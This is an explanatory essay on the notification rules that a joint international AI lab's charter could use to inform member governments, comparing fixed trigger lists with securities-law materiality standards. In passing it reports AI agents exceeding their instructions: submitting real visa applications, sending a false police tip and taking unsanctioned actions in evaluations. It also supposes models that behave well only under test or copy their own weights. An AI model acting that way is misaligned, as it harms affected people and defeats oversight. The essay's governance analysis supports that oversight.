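# Notification Triggers for an International AI Lab: When Management Must Inform Member Governments

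## What a notification trigger is and whom it would bind

A notification trigger is a rule in the founding documents of a joint international AI laboratory that obliges the lab to inform its member governments when a specified event occurs. The governments would jointly own and fund the lab, which would build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. No such lab exists, but several think tanks and academics have published designs for one, often with older intergovernmental ventures in mind, such as CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, or Intelsat, which began as a treaty organisation running communications satellites.

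The lab would need a notification rule because its staff would learn about developments much sooner than the member governments that own it. The governments' delegates would sit on a council that meets a few times a year. The director and senior staff (management) would run the lab from day to day, and researchers would test models during training. Word of a dangerous new model skill, a security breach or a decision to double the size of the next model could spread among staff weeks before the delegates next met.

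Proposals differ on which governments would be members. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, want the two leading rivals, the United States and China, to back a single lab. Public AI (2025) proposes an "Airbus for AI", a public-private lab for countries outside that rivalry, including Canada, Japan, South Korea and European countries. Whatever the membership, the governments would be paying for work they could not observe.

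### What the published designs provide

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), a blueprint from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, gives the fullest account of how a joint lab would be run. The proposed institution would cost €30–35 billion in its first three years. National political representatives on its governing board would appoint the executive director and approve major decisions to scale up or release models, but they would have no role in daily operations. The blueprint excludes them because governments that helped run the lab might steer money towards their own industries. Its model is the European Space Agency, where a council of member states sets strategy and a director general runs operations.

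Management would report to the board every quarter. Two boards of independent experts would advise the representatives and carry out audits, and staff who hid information without a clear security reason could have their programmes closed. However, the governance chapter does not require anyone to tell the board about a particular event when it happens. If a model showed an alarming skill the day after a quarterly report, management could wait three months to mention it without breaking any rule.

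Two proposals in the same blueprint seem to assume the missing duty. One is a safety framework that would tighten security and monitoring once models reach set capability levels, for instance in synthetic biology. The other is a governance plan with "predefined triggers" for changing the lab's own structure, such as by adding oversight bodies or requiring wider security clearances. Each works only if someone establishes that a model has crossed a threshold and tells the people who must act. Petropoulos and colleagues make an expert board and the director of security jointly responsible for daily adherence to the safety framework, but they don't specify who informs the governments or how quickly.

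*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, addresses what it calls AI bridge powers, countries with serious AI talent and computing capacity but too little of either to stay at the frontier alone. It recommends combining member-state oversight with operational autonomy for the appointed leadership. It adds that members could regularly share research findings, but it says this in a passage about dividing costs, licences and intellectual property, so the suggestion concerns the benefits of the work more than its dangers. The memo does not specify which events the leadership must report.

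*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, sorts AI systems into four tiers of risk. Anyone could build systems in the lowest tier without international restrictions, and licensed developers could build those in the second. Only a joint laboratory could build the third tier, and nobody could build the fourth until better safeguards existed. A council would set the thresholds, an agency would monitor and enforce them, and the laboratory would do the research. The list of these bodies and their roles does not include a duty for the laboratory to inform the council. The laboratory would have an obvious occasion to do so if testing showed that a model it began as a third-tier project belonged in the fourth. *A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy,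 2025), a later design from the same centre, takes Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, the highest-containment facilities for dangerous pathogens, as a precedent for governance. It also covers contingency measures for identifying and responding to global security threats, and a drafter would naturally put notification triggers there.

The most concrete text is a plain-English draft treaty appended to Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can.) The treaty would weight votes by investment and give the United States 52 per cent of them, enough to carry any ordinary decision alone. Half of the computing capacity would also be in the United States. Smaller members would therefore depend heavily on a written right to be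 informed, which the draft does not contain. One clause does resemble part of a trigger. An expert committee would decide, if necessary, when the project had reached AGI, and permanent arrangements would have to replace the interim treaty within five years of reaching it, or by 2045 if that came sooner.

These gaps look more like unfinished work than a deliberate choice. Forethought describes its note as closer to work in progress than its usual publications are, and the Oxford memo has only a few pages on structure. Still, anyone founding a joint lab from the existing literature would have to write the notification rules from scratch.

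### The parts of a trigger

A workable trigger specifies eight things. The table pairs each with a sample clause for a hypothetical lab whose member governments want to be told about sudden gains in hacking ability.

| Part | What it settles | Sample clause |
|---|---|---|
| Event | What kind of occurrence the rule covers | A model in training becomes better at breaking into computer networks |
| Measure | How the lab observes it | The number of successes on a fixed set of 100 simulated break-ins, run every two weeks |
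| Threshold | How large a change counts | At least 15 successes more than staff forecast before training began |
| Classification | Who decides that the event falls under the rule | The head of evaluations, who compares the two numbers |
| Deadline | How long the lab has, and from what moment | 72 hours after the score enters the test log |
| Recipient | To whom the lab owes the notice | One named official in each member government |
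| Content | What the notice must contain | The score, the forecast, who can use the model, what management has done, what remains unknown |
| Consequence of silence | What follows if no notice arrives | An emergency council session, at which the director must account for the failure |

Suppose staff forecast that a new model will achieve 30 successes. At 10 a.m. on a Tuesday, two thirds of the way through training, it achieves 52. The gap of 22 exceeds the threshold of 15, so management must notify member governments by 10 a.m. on Friday. The head of evaluations' opinion of the result doesn't affect this requirement.

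On Thursday afternoon the lab sends two pages to the named official in each capital. The notice gives both figures and states that fourteen employees can use the model and that management has cut its connection to the internet. It adds that nobody yet knows whether the model has become better at hacking in general or whether solutions to the test leaked into its training data. Training continues. The council is not due to meet for nine weeks, but its members can call an earlier session, question the director or do nothing.

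If management fails to report an event, the governments would have no reason to ask about it, since silence from a lab normally means that nothing has happened, and the emergency session would never take place. Drafters can address this by requiring a negative confirmation, a signed periodic statement that no reportable event has occurred. If the statement is due quarterly, a director who withheld a notice would have to send it late or sign a false statement at the end of the quarter.

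Small changes to the other parts would alter the outcome just as much. The threshold depends on a baseline, meaning the recorded forecast, plan or score against which the lab measures a change. If nobody had written down the figure of 30, the lab would have nothing to compare the result with. If the 72 hours ran from when staff confirmed the result, a month of repeat tests would delay the notice by a month. If the clause covered only "significant" gains in hacking ability, whether a gap of 22 counted could depend on who was judging.

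The rule binds the lab, which in practice means its management, because management controls what information the lab releases. This is simple where the lab employs its own researchers. But Forethought would contract the development work to one or more companies, and Petropoulos and colleagues would run many of their less sensitive programmes through partner institutions. In both arrangements, the first person to see a worrying result may work for another organisation, so the contracts would have to extend the duty to that organisation.

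Two related kinds of rule bind different parties. Existing AI reporting laws require private companies to report to public authorities that do not own them. Arms-control-style agreements bind states. For example, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement under which the United States and China would lead a group of states that cap the size of training runs. The agreement centres on verification because the parties do not trust one another. The owners of a joint lab would instead face the internal problem of getting timely information from an organisation that already works for them.

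### Notice, permission, pause and publication

A duty to notify does not change who decides. Management tells the member governments what has happened and carries on unless someone with the authority to intervene does so. Three other duties are easy to confuse with this one, and the published designs cover them more fully.

A duty to ask permission stops the work until the council has voted. Forethought would require two thirds of the votes, and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members, before the project deployed a model or released its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Petropoulos and colleagues would put significant scaling decisions to their board. Permission suits steps that management plans, but it is of little use for surprises. Management can't ask permission for an accident beforehand, and a model can gain an unexpected skill halfway through training,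 before any vote could take place.

A duty to pause requires a lab to stop an activity once a condition is met. Conjecture's *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* proposes a single facility with a monopoly on advanced AI development and with methods for aborting a training run at signs of dangerous capabilities. A lab could comply with a duty to pause without telling anyone outside, by stopping the run, fixing the fault and starting again. Forethought proposes giving the leadership of every founding member access to kill switches in the data centres, mainly to guard against the United States seizing the project. A government would have no reason to use its switch against a danger that arises inside a model until someone told it what the staff had seen.

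A notice goes to member governments, whereas a publication is open to everyone. Petropoulos and colleagues favour public progress reports and disclosure of what models can do, including models still in training, with secrecy as an exception for security reasons. A recipe for a cyberattack would fall under that exception, yet it is also what member governments would most want to know about. Management can include it in a confidential notice.

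The four duties can apply to the same event. In the invented case above, a charter might require the lab to notify member governments at 15 successes over forecast, pause at 30, obtain a vote before releasing the model, and publish a summary a year later. Notice disrupts the lab least, because work can continue while someone writes two pages. This is a reason to require it for milder events than would justify a pause. But because the work continues, a notice protects nobody unless a government that receives it can act on it.

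### Which events, and who decides

Drafters would have to cover four kinds of event. A capability jump is a larger rise in what a model can do than the lab had forecast, like the 22 extra break-ins. An unexpected evaluation result is a test outcome that contradicts what staff believed about a model's behaviour or safeguards, even if the model is no more capable than before. An example would be finding that a model behaves well only when it detects a test. Safety incidents include thefts of model weights, harmful actions by a model, failures of containment, and near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Plan changes are management decisions, such as a much larger training run, a dropped safety test or an earlier release date. Unlike the other three kinds, management knows about plan changes in advance and could report them before they take effect.

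For all four kinds, the hardest part to settle is classification, or deciding whether an event falls under a trigger. One view is that there should be a fixed list of mechanical triggers, which fire on measurable facts so that nobody has to judge importance. Another is that management should be trusted to apply a materiality standard, a duty to report whatever a reasonable recipient would consider important. A third is that an outsider with access to the raw results, such as a resident inspector or an independent panel, should decide instead of the lab.

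## The case for a fixed list of reportable events

The member governments would agree on a fixed list before training starts. An entry might be a test score, an amount of computation or the discovery of model weights on an outside server.

### Speed, argument and proof

The people who first see a worrying result are usually not the ones who talk to governments. If the charter contains a list, an engineer who sees a test score that is on it can look up the entry and send the message it calls for. Under a materiality standard, she has to convince her superior that the result matters. The superior may want a lawyer's opinion, and the lawyer may want the test repeated. Each step is reasonable, but together they can take weeks.

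A list also leaves less room for argument. Management will often have something to lose from a notice, such as a release date or the council's confidence in the director, and a general standard leaves it free to conclude that the event was not serious enough to report. Management would find it harder to dispute a numerical threshold that the governments set before anyone knew which model would reach it.

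Finally, a list makes a breach easier to prove. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic told the US government about twenty incomplete visa applications. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that Anthropic had instructed a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. The company discovered the incidents in late September and contacted the department on 8 October, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). A White House task force replied that it would not tolerate "delayed notification", but no federal rule set a deadline, so officials could not show that Anthropic had missed one. If the company had been required to give notice within 72 hours of discovery,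 the two dates would have shown whether it had complied.

A deadline of this kind would have helped the police in Philadelphia less. An Anthropic model sent them a false homicide tip in July, the company detected it in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. Most of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew of the event, and a deadline that starts at discovery can't shorten that part. The charter would also need to require the lab to look for reportable events, for instance by reviewing the logs of every test within a week.

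A government that suspects a missed notice has to establish when the score appeared and who saw it, which also requires records. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that American state laws oblige developers to report safety incidents but do not specify what evidence they must keep. According to Hoefer, voluntary federal guidance from October 2026 goes further and asks for tamper-resistant logs and a reconstruction of what the AI agents did. A joint lab's charter should make such logs compulsory.

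### When a rule is worth its cost

*Rules Versus Standards* (1992), by the legal scholar Louis Kaplow, is an influential economic account of this choice. It distinguishes rules, whose content is set before people act, from standards, whose content is set afterwards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at excessive speed is a standard, because a court decides later what was excessive. A rule takes more work to write because lawmakers must settle the answer in advance. A standard takes more work to apply because people must predict what a judge will think, and the judge must then decide each case. Rules are therefore worth the extra drafting when similar events recur, while standards suit events that are rare or vary a great deal.

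A simplified version of the comparison fits in one line. Let R and S be the costs of writing the rule and the standard, and let r and s be the costs of applying each of them once. The rule is cheaper overall if the number of applications, n, is large enough:

n > (R − S) / (s − r)

Suppose negotiating a list of score thresholds takes 400 working days and agreeing on a one-line materiality standard takes 20. Comparing a score with its threshold takes a tenth of a day, while deciding whether a score is material takes two days of staff and lawyers' time. The list takes 380 more days to negotiate but saves 1.9 days each time it is used, so it makes up the extra time after 200 uses.

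Whether events in a frontier lab recur that often depends on what one counts. Notices may be rare, but the question of whether to send one comes up with every test result. A lab that runs eight dangerous-capability tests every two weeks produces 208 results a year, and on these invented figures the list would save more time within the first year than it took to negotiate. With four tests, saving that much time would take almost two years. That could be too slow in a field where tests become outdated as models improve, because if the governments had to renegotiate the whole list every year, they would spend the 400 days every year.

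Some kinds of accident also seem to recur. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen cases of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems or people in ten evaluation runs, although these runs were tests of what models could do and not ordinary research. The paper also cites the AI Incident Database, a public register whose yearly count rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. That count covers AI incidents in general, so it is weak evidence of how often one lab would face a reportable event.

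The theft of a model's weights might happen once in a decade, so frequency alone would not justify a rule for it. The case for a rule is that the event is easy to describe, which makes the rule easy to write, and that the governments would want to hear of it quickly. The case for a list is weakest for events that are both rare and hard to describe, such as a model influencing its overseers in a way nobody has seen before. Kaplow's reasoning favours a standard for those events, and a charter can include both a list and a standard.

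### Three triggers for a centralised project

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, comes close to proposing such a list. Her paper, which draws on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, imagines that the US government has brought the development of AGI into one project under its own control. Technical teams in the project would have to report on three occasions:

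- at regular intervals, for example every quarter;
- each time effective compute grows by a set multiple (effective compute is training computation adjusted for better algorithms, a rough proxy for capability);
- whenever a model shows a capability on a list drawn up in advance.

She gives three reasons for reporting so early in a model's development. Serious harm could occur before release, during training or internal use. Developers can't reliably predict which skills a model will acquire. And capabilities may improve in sudden steps, leaving little time for a warning. The list would have to name the exact capabilities and the tests that detect them, and she finds no existing framework that does this adequately. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required companies to notify the government of very large training runs and share the results of safety exercises, but it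 didn't require specific tests or a report when a particular capability emerged.

The compute trigger is the most mechanical of the three. Hastings-Woodhouse notes in a footnote that OpenAI had committed to testing its models at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase. Over a hundredfold increase, the number of reports is the largest whole number n for which the multiple raised to the power n is at most 100. The table also shows the effect within a single run, assuming that the previous model used one unit of effective compute and the new run uses one unit a day for 100 days.

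| Report at every | Points at which a report falls due | Number of reports | Longest gap without a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 | 6 | 36 days |
| 4x | 4, 16, 64 | 3 | 48 days |
| 6x | 6, 36 | 2 | 64 days |

The reports bunch together at the start of the run, when the new model has barely overtaken the old one. At 2x and 6x, the longest gap comes at the end, when the model is most capable. A drafter could fix this by adding a report every two weeks during training. Over longer periods, quarterly reports would often arrive before those triggered by doubling. The doubling rule produces more reports than a quarterly schedule only if effective compute more than doubles each quarter, or grows more than sixteenfold in a year.

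The multiples date from early editions of the company frameworks, published in 2023 and 2024, which the companies have since revised. They show what interval developers once thought workable and should not be taken as current commitments. A charter that referred to a company's framework would change whenever the company changed it, so the governments should write their own multiple into the text. They would also have to fix the method of calculation. For example, suppose the charter requires a report at a multiple of two, and a run uses 1.7 times as much computation as the last one. If better algorithms are estimated to add 15 per cent, the result is 1.96 and management need not report the run. If the estimate is 20 per cent, the result is 2.04 and it must.

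Hastings-Woodhouse wants the threshold for reporting a capability to sit well below the threshold for pausing work, and she would set it very conservatively while the science of testing is immature. The gap gives the recipients time to decide what to do, so its size should depend on how quickly they can act. The hypothetical lab's charter requires a notice at 15 simulated break-ins above forecast and a pause at 30, a gap of 15. If the score rises by four every two weeks, a director who can act within two weeks needs a gap of four. A council that takes six weeks to meet and agree needs a gap of twelve, and one that takes ten weeks needs twenty, which is more than the charter provides.

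The reports she proposes would go from technical teams to the project's leadership (a board and selected officials in the executive branch) and to internal audit and risk-monitoring teams. For urgent cases, she suggests a system modeled on CRITIC, which the US set up in 1959 to send the President and other senior officials intelligence about grave threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. According to a 1979 account, any official could write a message, but only the National Security Agency could transmit it, and it went to all recipients simultaneously.

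A joint lab would need a second step to get reports to member governments. If technical teams reported only to the leadership, the information would stop with management, which the notification rule is supposed to bind. The charter would have to require management to forward the report, or have staff send it to management and the member governments at the same time. The second option is faster and harder to block, but some of the results governments receive will turn out to be errors.

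With several governments involved, members also have to negotiate the list itself. The leadership of a national project could add an entry in an afternoon, whereas a joint lab might need a vote of its members. But a fixed list protects the smaller members. Forethought's draft treaty gives the United States a built-in majority, so management might be tempted to inform the US government first and the others at its convenience. A list that names the recipients and sets a single deadline would make that a breach.

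### Reporting duties at the end of 2026

Several governments already require AI companies to report listed events. The table relies mainly on *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff that the evaluation organisation METR published in January.

| Instrument and status | Event | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53; in force since January 2026 | Death or injury from loss of control; a catastrophic risk that materialises; unauthorised access to weights that leads to death or injury; a model that deceptively subverts its developer's controls | 15 days from discovery | California Office of Emergency Services |
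| California, SB 53 | An incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
| California, SB 53; large developers only | Summary of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of models | Every three months, or on another agreed schedule | California Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, RAISE Act; in force from 1 January 2027 | Safety incidents, on lines similar to California's | 72 hours | State authorities |
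| Illinois, SB 315; adopted | Framework similar to California's, plus an independent compliance audit | Audit every year from 2028 | The auditor, for the audit |
| EU AI Act, Code of Practice; enforceable from August 2026 | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | European AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days | European AI Office |
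| EU Code of Practice | Death of a person | 10 days | European AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | European AI Office |
| White House demand; 9 October 2026, no legal force of its own | "Incidents", undefined | "Immediately" | Not specified in the general demand |

Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's survey of the new requirements, mentions the Illinois audits. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) says that SB 53 inspired both the Illinois and the New York frameworks. Similar frameworks can still have different deadlines. New York, for example, changed the deadline from fifteen days to three. A drafter who wants the Illinois time limits should therefore take them from the Illinois Act.

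The European rules illustrate Kaplow's distinction. The AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", which is a standard. The Code of Practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply, turns that standard into four deadlines. Companies that don't sign must show compliance in another adequate way. The Code also requires an interim report at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved and a final report within 60 days after that, so the first notice can be short.

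Similar lists can treat the same event differently. If thieves copied a model's weights and nobody was harmed, a signatory of the Code would have five days to tell the AI Office. Under the weights entry in California's list, the developer would not have to report the theft until it led to death or injury. A joint lab should follow the European wording, because its member governments would want to act before anyone used the stolen model.

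Both incident lists consist mainly of harms and breaches that have already occurred. Neither includes an entry for a model that has become much more capable than its developer expected. California's quarterly summaries might reveal such a change, but up to three months late. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that a company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty under American law to disclose it if no sector-specific rule applies and there is no data breach, effect on investors or harm to consumers. These laws are useful models for a joint lab's incident entries, but they contain no counterpart to Hastings-Woodhouse's second and third triggers.

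The White House demand has a different status from the other entries. After Anthropic's disclosure, the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump had created five days earlier, said that immediate incident reporting was "not optional" for all AI companies. Curi and colleagues note that the statement did not explain how the government would enforce the demand or punish a company that ignored it. The statement cited an agreement with leading laboratories, evidently the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes as voluntary. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, in the Slovenian daily *Delo*, adds that the Accord sets no reporting deadlines, that the task force is not a regulator, and that no federal law or regulation requires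 AI companies to report safety incidents to the government.

Officials soon treated mandatory reporting as an open question. On 17 October, task force head Jay Clayton cited the visa applications as a reason for considering it, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. The task force's recommendations are due at the start of February 2027. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that in late November companies were still deciding how, when and what to report.

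The demand is therefore a political instruction, though it may still have some effect because the government has other powers over these companies. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of designing the reporting process, threatened to use export controls against companies that do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*. But a company that wanted to obey could not tell from the statement which events count as incidents or when the reporting period begins, details that a fixed list would specify.

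### Events that nobody listed

The main objection to a fixed list is that it can include only events its drafters foresee. The visa applications are an example. The State Department processed none of them and reported no damage to its systems, nobody was hurt, and the model seems to have been trying to finish the task it had been given. On the known facts, the episode fits none of the incident entries in the Californian or European lists. Yet within hours of hearing about it, officials were calling it a critical national security obligation to report such incidents. The larger breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 raises the same question about SB 53.

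Schwab and colleagues summarise a comparison by Gomez and others that found three more general gaps in the two regimes. Neither regime has a way to add up related incidents that individually fall below the threshold, requires reports of near misses, or lets anyone escalate an event because its harm would be irreversible.

Better drafting could close these particular gaps. Kaplow warned against comparing a crude rule with a finely tailored standard, since a rule can be as detailed as its drafters have the resources to make it. A charter could, for example, require a notice after the fifth minor containment failure in a month. The October federal guidance already defines a near miss, according to Hoefer, as an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. A control incident is one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions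 that compromise its operator's safeguards, whether or not anyone outside is affected. That would probably cover the visa applications. But someone would still have to judge whether an action was "significant" or a risk was "reasonably foreseeable".

Even a detailed list can miss an event that its drafters never imagined. Supporters of a list have two answers, and the first is to revise it on a fixed schedule. Lawmakers have begun to do something like this. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and by November Singer and colleagues were arguing that California must ensure the government receives sufficient information on serious incidents. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that the state published recommendations for further AI safety legislation on 18 November.

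A joint lab could revise its list more often than a legislature could, since the council already meets several times a year, but one member might block a change that embarrassed it. To discourage this, the charter could lower every numerical threshold by a quarter if the council missed the annual deadline for adopting a new list. The governments would then receive more notices than they wanted until they agreed on one.

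Adding an unlisted event to the list after it happens helps only if that kind of event happens again. To cover the first occurrence, the list needs a residual clause, a final entry that covers any other event of comparable seriousness. Courts often read general words at the end of a list as covering only things of the same kind as the specific entries before them. If those entries were all thefts and injuries, management could argue that a strange test result fell outside the clause. The charter should therefore state that the clause applies whether or not the event resembles anything on the list.

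A residual clause is a small materiality standard, and it brings back the delays and arguments that the list was meant to remove, but only for unlisted events. Listed events keep their fixed deadlines. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal for a dissent channel could also make the clause less dependent on management. Technical staff who thought a danger was going unreported could put their case to a panel, anonymously if they wished. In a joint lab, the charter could make a written objection from, say, three researchers reportable in itself. The governments would then hear of an event that nobody had foreseen, provided that three researchers recognised it and were willing to object.

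## The case for management judgement: material events in securities law

Even a fixed list leaves some events to judgement if it has a residual clause. Supporters of a materiality standard would rely mainly on judgement instead of naming the events beforehand. American securities law has long used such a standard to decide what companies must tell investors. Drafters can draw on its developed legal test and on considerable evidence of how managers use their discretion.

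### Why insiders might judge better than a list

A test score leaves out facts that determine how much it matters. In the invented example, the model achieved 52 simulated break-ins against a forecast of 30. If the extra 22 came from leaked solutions, the score would reveal little about the model's hacking ability, but the list would still require a notice. Now suppose the model scores 38, but the eight extra successes are all against the control systems of power stations, which no earlier model could enter. The gap is below the threshold of 15, so management would not have to tell anyone, even though most governments would much rather hear about this result than the first.

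An evaluator who had watched both sets of tests could probably tell them apart in an afternoon, but the drafters of the charter, writing a year earlier, could not have. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes American accounting rules, took a similar view when it refused to set numerical thresholds for importance, writing that "materiality judgments can properly be made only by those who have all the facts."

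Staff often suspect that something is wrong well before they can prove it. A materiality standard can make a strong suspicion reportable, whereas a listed trigger usually requires a definite fact.

### How US courts define a material fact

The standard definition of "material" comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries had bought 34 per cent of TSC, whose board then proposed to exchange all of TSC's assets for National's securities. The two companies sent shareholders a proxy statement, a document asking them to vote for the deal. Northway, a shareholder, sued because the statement omitted several facts. One was a bank's opinion that the warrants (rights to buy National's shares later) included in the payment were worth about $3.50 each, when their market price was $5.25. By the appeal court's calculation, the lower value reduced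 the premium for owners of common stock from 22 per cent to 2 per cent.

The appeal court had treated a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The Supreme Court thought this standard was too low, because managers who feared being sued would bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". It required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider the fact important in deciding how to vote. The fact must be likely to have significantly altered the "total mix" of information available, even if it would not have changed the vote. The Court added that judges should resolve doubts about an omission in favour of shareholders, since management controls what goes into a proxy statement.

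A charter could adopt both parts, with "a reasonable member government" in place of the shareholder. Management would then not have to report every oddity, but in a doubtful case it should send the notice. The history of the case is less encouraging, because the courts disagreed and the dispute was still unresolved more than six years after the shareholders received the statement in November 1969. The trial judge refused to decide the matter without a trial, the appeal judges held that the omissions were plainly material, and in June 1976 the Supreme Court reversed them and left the question of the premium for a trial.

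The *TSC* definition is harder to apply to an event that may never happen, which was the problem in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988; text on FindLaw). Basic, a maker of materials for the steel industry, publicly denied three times that it was discussing a merger. But it had been talking to Combustion Engineering, which bought it in December 1978 for $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold after the first denial sued. Basic argued that merger talks become material only when the parties agree in principle on price and structure.

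The Supreme Court rejected this bright line. It adopted a test from a 1968 appeal case, under which the materiality of an uncertain event depends on its probability balanced against its magnitude. A merger matters so much to a small company that merger talks can be material even while they are still quite likely to fail. The Court thought treating any single fact as decisive "must necessarily be overinclusive or underinclusive", which is also the main argument against a fixed list of notification triggers.

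Companies had defended the bright line with three arguments that a lab's management might also use. The first was that news of tentative talks would mislead investors. The Court replied, quoting a lower court, that this treated investors as "nitwits" who could not understand that mergers sometimes fail. A director who withheld a preliminary result for fear that governments would overreact would be assuming the same of them. The second argument was that early talks need secrecy. The Court held that the need for secrecy may affect when a company must disclose a fact, but not whether the fact is important. A charter should also separate these questions, so that management can't call an event unimportant because it wants to keep it secret. The third argument was that managers find a clear line easier to follow. The Court agreed, but did not think convenience justified ignoring the purpose of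 the law.

*Basic* also suggests how an outsider could check management's judgement afterwards. To estimate how likely a merger had seemed at the time, the Court recommended looking at what senior people did, such as whether the board had passed resolutions or instructed investment bankers. If a lab's director described an odd transfer of data as a false alarm, but had hired a forensic firm and changed every password that evening, the governments would have good evidence that management took it seriously.

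### Weak evidence of a serious danger

Matrixx, the company in the third leading case, made a cold remedy called Zicam that brought in about 70 per cent of its sales. Doctors had told the company that some users had lost their sense of smell. Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Gives Guidance on Materiality Standard Under Federal Securities Laws* (2011) recounts that Matrixx did not disclose these reports or nine lawsuits, and issued a press release calling talk of a link "completely unfounded and misleading". When investors sued, Matrixx argued that the reports could not be material because they were too few to be statistically significant.

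The Supreme Court disagreed unanimously. Medical researchers, and sometimes the US drug regulator, act on evidence that is not statistically significant, so a reasonable investor might too. A few reports of illness are not automatically material, since people who take a drug can fall ill for other reasons. Something more is needed, and it can come from the source, content or context of the reports.

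This reasoning applies closely to AI testing, where the most alarming behaviour may also be rare. Suppose a new model tries to copy its own weights to another machine in three of 1,000 test runs, and the previous model never did in 1,000. If both models were equally prone to the behaviour, all three cases would fall in the new model's runs by chance about one time in eight. The usual threshold for statistical significance is one in twenty or less, so the difference is not significant. A member government would still want to know about it, and under the reasoning in *Matrixx*, management could not justify withholding it solely because it was not statistically significant.

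Under the anti-fraud rules at issue in the same decision, companies have no general duty to disclose every material fact. They must disclose one only if their other statements would be misleading without it, so a company can often avoid disclosure by saying less. A lab under such rules could therefore stay silent about the three runs if it had made no statement about the model's safety. Drafters who borrow the definition of materiality would also have to write a duty to disclose into the charter.

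### *Basic*'s test with numbers

Suppose the lab's security staff notice unusual traffic leaving the computers that hold a model's weights. Assume theft of the weights would cause €10 billion of harm, and member governments would want to know about any event whose expected harm (probability times magnitude) exceeds €50 million.

| Time | What staff know | Probability of theft | Expected harm | Material? |
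|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Traffic is unusually heavy; such alerts are nearly always harmless | 0.3% | €30 million | No |
| Wednesday | The data went to a server that nobody at the lab rents | 4% | €400 million | Yes |
| Following Tuesday | The amount of data matches one section of the weights | 40% | €4 billion | Yes |
| Three weeks later | A researcher finds the weights on an outside server | Close to 100% | About €10 billion | Yes |

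If the charter's only relevant entry were the discovery of weights on an outside server, it would require a notice after three weeks. Under the materiality standard, management should report on the first Wednesday, while the governments could still help trace the data. The test also excludes minor matters. If the lab were 90 per cent sure that someone had stolen a list of staff telephone numbers, and such a theft would cause €1 million of harm, the expected harm would be €900,000, far below the threshold.

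But the result depends on management's estimates. At €10 billion, the event becomes material at a probability of 0.5 per cent. If the head of security puts the chance on Wednesday at 4 per cent and the director puts it at 0.4 per cent, the director's figure gives €40 million, which requires no notice. Nobody can measure a probability that finely from one odd log entry, so the governments would struggle to show later that the director had been unreasonable.

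The magnitude is just as open to dispute. Management may count only the cost of retraining the model and the loss of its lead, while the governments also worry about what a hostile state could do with the weights. If the governments put the harm at €50 billion, even the director's 0.4 per cent gives an expected harm of €200 million, which requires a notice. The *TSC* definition favours the governments' figure because it depends on what matters to the recipient. The charter should state that magnitude is judged by what matters to the governments.

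The Court did not expect anyone to do this multiplication literally, and in a footnote it quoted an advisory committee's view that no numerical formula can capture materiality. The calculation is still useful for finding the source of a disagreement. If two people agree on the magnitude but reach different answers, they must disagree about the probability, and they can then discuss the evidence for it.

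### The 5 per cent rule of thumb

Managers and auditors have often wanted a simpler method. A common rule of thumb treated an accounting error of less than 5 per cent as immaterial unless the circumstances were especially bad, such as self-dealing by senior management. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator, did not object to using 5 per cent as a first step, but they found no basis in law or accounting for relying on it alone (*Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99*, 1999).

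The bulletin lists circumstances that can make a small error material, several of which have close counterparts in a lab:

- The error hides a change in a trend. A lab might have a score that is within forecast only because staff left out the latest test.
- The error hides a failure to meet expectations. Management might have told the council that a safeguard would work by June, and it narrowly failed.
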